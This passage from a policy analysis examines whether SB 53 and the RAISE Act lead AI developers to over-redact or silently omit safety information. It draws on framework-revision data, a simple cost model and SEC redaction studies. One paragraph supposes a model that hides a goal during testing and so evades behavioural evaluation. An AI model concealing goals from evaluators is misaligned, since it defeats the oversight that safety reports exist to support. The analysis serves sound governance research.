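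Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. On the strict measure, companies did not fully announce 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies were therefore about as likely to mention the general subject of either kind of change, but less likely to make clear what had changed when they weakened, removed or relocated a commitment.

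Zhu also compared revisions before and after SB 53 took effect. The strict rate was 60% before and 67% after, although the law requires large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks. The comparison covers only three revisions before and five after, so it can't show what effect the law had. The later group also includes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which isn't the company's SB 53 framework. Without it, the later rate is still 67% (102 of 153 changes).

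The exact percentages are uncertain. Claude models did the first round of coding and the independent checks, while Zhu wrote the rules and settled disagreements, so no second person coded the changes independently. The models' coding often differed from Zhu's on whether a change was fully or only partially announced. On a sample of 50 commitments, coding by two other Claude models gave strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with 58% for Zhu's. Counting by document section instead of by commitment lowers the overall strict rate to 49%. The finding that companies leave many changes unexplained looks fairly robust, but "about half to two-thirds" is a safer estimate than "64%".

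Neither study set out to count redactions. Zhu's method can find words that a company published and later dropped, but it can't find information that the company never published or show why the words were dropped. For example, xAI's December 2025 framework allowed it to deploy a model only if the model gave dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. The June 2026 version has a general standard of acceptable risk instead. The two versions don't show whether xAI stopped using the limit or only stopped publishing it. If xAI stopped using it, the company changed its framework and might have owed the public a justification, but if xAI still uses it internally, leaving it out would be much closer to a redaction.

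## Do the provisions invite too much redaction?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act probably give developers an incentive to redact a little too much, but they give them a stronger one to leave awkward facts out of a document from the start. A rule that only made redaction harder could therefore lead developers to omit more instead. Most published criticism concerns whether anyone can check what developers disclose under SB 53, and it applies to redactions only by extension.

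### The case that they do

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation comes closest to the view that the provisions invite too much redaction, because it doubts that California can reliably find out whether companies comply. Several features of the redaction clause support that doubt.

The developer decides whether its own redactions are justified, and a company that has just had a bad test result is poorly placed to judge whether the public would be safer not knowing about it. A court can overrule the developer, which is the best reply to this objection, but most redactions will never reach a court.

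The grounds are also broad. A developer that can't show that a test score is a trade secret may be able to argue instead that publishing it would endanger the public or help a foreign government. A defender of the clause can point out that dangerous information comes in many kinds, and that the redaction must be necessary whichever ground the developer picks. That answers the objection fairly well for a laboratory step or an alarm setting, but less well for trade secrets, because outsiders can rarely tell how much a piece of information is worth to a competitor.

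A developer may shorten its justification for a redaction if a full one would do harm, so a developer with a weak national security claim can publish the same vague sentence as one with a strong claim. The developer must still explain as much as it safely can, and readers may start to distrust one whose notices are always vague. But no rule about public notices can solve this problem completely, because an explanation detailed enough to prove the claim might reveal the secret. To check such a claim, someone would have to read the redacted text in confidence.

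The last argument is that outsiders can't check. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, compare the access that AI laws and policies seem to assume with the access that independent evaluators actually have. Of the seven cases they discuss most closely, SB 53 is the only one they put in their worst category. (They also write that SB 53 dropped civil penalties, which is wrong, but their point about access doesn't depend on it.)

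A model that hides a goal during testing can produce the same results as a model with no hidden goal, so even an unredacted report wouldn't let readers confirm that the goal is absent. A defender of the redaction clause could therefore argue that redaction is a small part of a larger problem. That's true, but unnecessary redactions can still do harm by hiding failed tests, from which readers can learn a lot.

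### The case that they do not

This view is closest to that of Senator Wiener and the other supporters of SB 53's "trust but verify" approach. The trade groups objected to having to justify redactions, which is also some evidence that the clause limits what companies can do.

The provisions allow only necessary redactions, so a developer's lawyers have to ask whether they could defend each one. Many companies obey rules like this even when they don't expect to be caught breaking them. The reply is that "necessary" leaves room for honest disagreement, and the developer's lawyers will tend to settle doubtful cases in its favour.

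Visible redactions also draw questions. Some evidence for this comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates US financial markets. Kolev, Lee and Neamtiu found that companies that redacted contracts in their public filings were more likely to get letters from the SEC questioning those filings, and took longer to resolve the SEC's questions. The link was stronger for letters about proprietary information. But the SEC has staff who review filings. Nobody in California has the equivalent job for safety reports, so a suspicious redaction might draw questions only from journalists and researchers, whom the developer can ignore.

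A developer must keep the full text, and some of the employees who have read it can report the company to the attorney general, so the developer can't be sure that a false justification for a redaction will stay secret. This deters flagrant lies, but it does much less to stop a company from removing a whole paragraph when removing one sentence would have been enough, because few employees would risk their careers over that.

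Developers also benefit when people believe them. Steptoe, a law firm, warns clients that they could lose goodwill among people who use AI if they fail to comply. A hospital choosing between two models may prefer the one with the more complete safety report, and a company that redacts carefully can invite an outsider to confirm that it has done so, as Anthropic did with METR. However, candour helps a developer only if customers can recognise it. If one developer discloses a weakness and another leaves the subject out of its report, the hospital may choose the less candid company.

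### A simple model of the choice

The arguments about incentives are easier to compare with numbers. Suppose a developer wants to hide a fact and has no good ground for redacting it. If it cares only about money, it will redact when

D > p × F

where D is what publishing the fact would cost the developer, p is the chance that someone successfully challenges the redaction, and F is the penalty. With a 5% chance and California's maximum penalty of $1 million, the threshold is $50,000. The developer would publish a fact that would cost it $40,000 in lost sales but redact one that would cost it $60,000.

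The 5% is invented, as are all the probabilities and business costs here, but it isn't absurdly low, because a challenge has to get through several stages. If there is a 20% chance that a reader raises a serious doubt, a 50% chance that the attorney general then investigates, and a 50% chance that the investigation ends in a penalty, the overall chance of a penalty is 5%.

| Chance of a successful challenge | $1 million penalty | $3 million penalty | $10 million penalty |
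|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| 5% | $50,000 | $150,000 | $500,000 |
| 20% | $200,000 | $600,000 | $2 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | $1.5 million | $5 million |

The $3 million column is New York's maximum for a repeat violation from 2027, and the $10 million column is the maximum in California's bill before the legislature lowered it. Checking redactions more often can deter developers as much as raising the penalty, because a 50% chance of losing $1 million is as strong a deterrent as a 5% chance of losing $10 million.

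Reputation changes the result a great deal. Suppose a successful challenge would also cost the developer $20 million in lost business, and any visible gap costs it $100,000 because some customers become suspicious. At a 5% chance, the threshold becomes

5% × ($1 million + $20 million) + $100,000 = $1.15 million

That is 23 times the original threshold, and nearly all of the increase comes from the $20 million. If customers hardly notice safety reports, that figure should be much smaller, which would make the threshold much lower.

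The developer can also leave the fact out when it writes the document. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that anyone shows the document to be incomplete or misleading, since there is no gap to attract attention. Larkfield, the imaginary company from earlier sections, has a test result that would cost it $600,000 to publish:

| What Larkfield does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Publishes the result | $600,000 |
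| Redacts it | $1,150,000 |
| Leaves it out | $210,000 |

Larkfield leaves it out. Making redaction riskier wouldn't change its decision, because redaction was already its most expensive choice.

Now suppose Larkfield has good grounds for hiding the result, so the chance of a successful challenge to a redaction is only 0.1%. Redacting would then cost it $121,000, which is less than omission. On these figures, developers redact when they have good grounds and omit when they don't. A reviewer could therefore approve nearly every redaction in a report that omitted important facts. METR's experience with Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 partly fits this pattern, though one voluntary report isn't enough to confirm it. METR accepted most of the redactions but learned at least as much from information the company had never included.

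The model leaves out several things:

- A developer that loses a challenge may have to publish the fact anyway. Allowing for this raises the original threshold only from $50,000 to about $52,600 at a 5% chance, but it doubles the threshold, from $500,000 to $1 million, at a 50% chance.
- The penalty may be far below the maximum, and a second bad redaction in the same report might add little to it.
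- Managers don't always act in the company's interest. Someone whose bonus depends on a successful launch may care more about this month's headlines than about a lawsuit in two years.
- Some people redact too much out of honest caution. A company can publish a passage later if it turns out to be harmless, but it can't take back a dangerous one. Fines do little about this kind of over-redaction, whereas a second opinion from an expert might.
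- The developer counts only its own costs. The harm to readers who make decisions without the missing fact doesn't appear anywhere in the calculation.

### What happened when the SEC stopped approving redactions in advance

US public companies have to file their important contracts with the SEC, which publishes them. Until 2019, a company that wanted to hide part of a contract, such as a price, normally had to ask the SEC for permission and hand over the full text. Since 2 April 2019, companies have been able to redact contracts without asking (Holmes, Moloney and Titera, 2019, *SEC Issues Guidance Relating to New Rules and Procedures*). The redacted information had to be immaterial, meaning not important to investors, and likely to cause competitive harm if published. These criteria stayed the same when the SEC stopped requiring advance requests (Arnold & Porter, 2019), so the change is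 a fairly good test of what companies do when they can judge their own redactions.

SEC Commissioner Robert Jackson voted against it, predicting that "firms will now feel more free to redact as they wish" (quoted by Holmes and colleagues).

Thompson, Urcan and Yoon (2022), in *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?*, tested whether the redacted information was unimportant. They compared filings from January 2007 to April 2019 that contained redacted contracts with those that contained complete ones, and measured how quickly share prices absorbed new information over 253 trading days, about a year. Prices adjusted more slowly after a redacted filing. Company insiders also traded significantly more shares just after one, which suggests that they knew something valuable that other investors didn't.

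The researchers also found that companies redacted 23% more often after the SEC stopped approving redactions in advance, according to *Redacted* (2023), an article from Yoon's business school, SMU Cox. Insider trading around redacted filings became more pronounced, but share prices didn't adjust any more slowly than before.

The 23% rise doesn't prove that companies abused their new freedom. Applying to the SEC took time and money, so some companies may have published harmless secrets before 2019 to avoid the paperwork. SMU Cox reports that profitable companies and those that spent heavily on research were more likely to start redacting, and these companies have the most to protect. The increase in insider trading is more worrying, because it suggests the extra redactions included facts investors would have wanted.

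Later work makes both increases look less certain. Alferov's doctoral dissertation, *The Impact of Change in the Legal Definition of Confidentiality* (2026), used a larger sample that ran until the SEC next revised the rule, and found smaller increases in redaction and insider trading. That revision dropped the requirement of competitive harm, so companies could redact immaterial information that they customarily and actually treated as private (Troutman Pepper, 2020). Alferov found that redactions didn't become more frequent after the revision, and that insider trading linked to them fell.

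*The Unintended Consequences of Deregulating Confidential Treatments* (Han, 2026), another dissertation, looked at companies' motives instead. Before the 2019 change, companies with more competitors redacted more, as expected if they were protecting secrets. Afterwards that link weakened, and redaction became more closely linked with needlessly complex financial reports. Companies that redacted more after 2019 were also more likely to manage their earnings later, for example by cutting useful spending to hit a profit target. These are correlations, but they are what one would expect if some managers used redaction to make their companies harder to understand.

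Approval in advance didn't prevent this completely. Dichu Bao, Yongtae Kim and Lixin Su studied companies' redaction requests to the SEC under the old procedure (*Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022). Managers don't announce their private bad news, so the researchers estimated it from investors' bets against a company's shares, after removing other reasons for those bets. Companies with more apparent bad news asked to redact more in the next quarter. The link was stronger where large investors monitored the company less closely and where the chief executive's pay depended more on the share price.

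Bao and his co-authors also found that requests made when there seemed to be bad news tended to precede poor results, while the others tended to precede good ones. The second group looks like ordinary protection of valuable secrets. An AI developer's redactions could easily be a similar mixture, so evidence that some are dishonest wouldn't show that most are.

The comparison with SB 53 has limits, because the rules differ:

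| | SEC before April 2019 | SEC since April 2019 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides first? | The SEC | The company | The developer |
| Does the regulator see the full text? | Yes | If its staff ask | Not on request |
| May a redaction hide something important to readers? | No | No | Yes, if a permitted ground makes it necessary |
| What must the public version include? | Marks where text is missing | Marks and a standard statement on the first page | The character and justification of the redaction, as far as the ground permits |

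State oversight of redactions under SB 53 is weaker than the SEC's, even after 2019. The SEC's *Confidential Treatment Applications Submitted Pursuant to Rules 406 and 24b-2* (2019) confirms that its staff can still ask for an unredacted copy. This weaker oversight suggests that over-redaction could be worse under SB 53. But an AI developer has to explain its redactions more specifically than a company that repeats a standard statement, and a few famous developers get much closer scrutiny than thousands of public companies.

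Safety information also has no equivalent of a share price. Researchers can measure what investors lost when a company hid a price, but not how much worse off the public is without a virology result. And California never approved redactions in advance, so nobody can compare AI developers' behaviour before and after a similar change. The SEC studies give reason to expect some abuse, but the 23% figure can't be applied to AI companies.

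A contract also exists in full before a company files it, whereas an AI developer writes its report for publication and can leave things out more easily. Yet even with contracts, *Do firms follow the SEC's confidential treatment protocols?* (Saavedra, 2023), a study of loan agreements from before the 2019 change, found that most companies withheld information that might have been important without following the SEC's procedure. Almost 73% of the agreements lacked some information, usually because the lender's fees were in a separate letter that the company hadn't filed. Fewer than 1% mentioned a request for permission to redact.

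Saavedra told UCLA Anderson Review that he would need the missing fee letters to judge more clearly how significant the information was. Still, his findings are the best outside support for the worry about omission under SB 53, because many companies seem to have avoided the redaction procedure by putting sensitive facts in a different document.

### What would each remedy change?

California could let officials ask for the full text of any redacted document, as SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act would have done. Under the SEC's current procedure, which could serve as a model, staff ask the company for an unredacted copy with the hidden passages highlighted, and may ask it to justify the redactions. According to Holmes and colleagues, the SEC publishes its first request and the letter that closes the review, but not the discussion in between. The SEC then destroys the unredacted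 copy if the company has followed the right procedure.

In the model, this would raise the chance of a successful challenge. If that chance rose from 5% to 20%, redacting Larkfield's bad result would cost $4.3 million instead of $1.15 million. Larkfield would still leave the result out, because doing so would cost $210,000. Officials would also need to store dangerous text safely and find people who could understand it. Checking a random sample of reports would reduce both burdens and keep developers from predicting which redactions officials would read.

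In their Carnegie report, Ziosi and her co-authors want California to make sure the government receives enough information about serious AI incidents. Better incident reports would help officials decide which redactions to question, though they wouldn't reveal the redacted text.

An independent expert can judge whether a biology passage is dangerous, which a state lawyer probably can't. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require audits that include unredacted documents. A similar rule in California would help with overcautious redactions as well as dishonest ones. California would also need the stronger evaluation capacity that the Carnegie report calls for, because audits accomplish little without enough qualified reviewers.

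A reviewer who reads only the unredacted report can judge the redactions but won't discover an omitted test, while one who can also ask questions and inspect the underlying results might. Seth and Sankarapu would go further and give outside evaluators access to measurements of what happens inside a model, starting with voluntary pilots. This would help test whether a developer's safety claims are true, which a review of its documents can't do alone.

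**A standard redaction log.** Each document could end with a table of its redactions in a fixed format. Larkfield's entry for the sentence about its login page might look like this:

| Place | Amount removed | Kind of information | Ground | Expected harm | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page 30 | One sentence | Where three attempts to copy the weights began | Cybersecurity | An intruder could avoid an alarm | 1 June 2027 |

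A redaction log would cost little, and developers could adopt one without a new law. Readers could count redactions, compare companies and see which ones relied most on vague grounds. The review date would also address text that stays hidden long after the danger has passed. But readers couldn't tell from the log whether an entry is true, and companies might soon fill it with stock phrases. The log would be much more useful if officials or auditors could read the full text.

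**A minimum level of detail** is the only one of the four remedies aimed directly at omission. A rule could require developers to report certain facts about every test they run under their frameworks, such as what it measured, the threshold for concern, the score and the number of attempts. A developer that wanted to hide one of those facts would have to redact it openly and give a reason. Redactions would probably become more common, which would be an improvement if they replaced silent omissions.

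The main objection to detailed rules is that they could go out of date. Ziosi and her co-authors also expect California's early decisions to shape how it manages risks for years, so a bad choice could last. A rule that specified what to report about each test, but not which tests to run, would let developers change their methods.

If the rule raised the chance of exposing an omission from 1% to 10%, leaving out the bad result would cost Larkfield $2.1 million, so it would publish the result at a cost of $600,000. But if publishing cost $1.5 million, Larkfield would redact the result instead, because that would cost $1.15 million. It would publish this more damaging result only if California also made redactions easier to check. State access would raise the cost of redaction to $4.3 million, making publication the cheapest choice.
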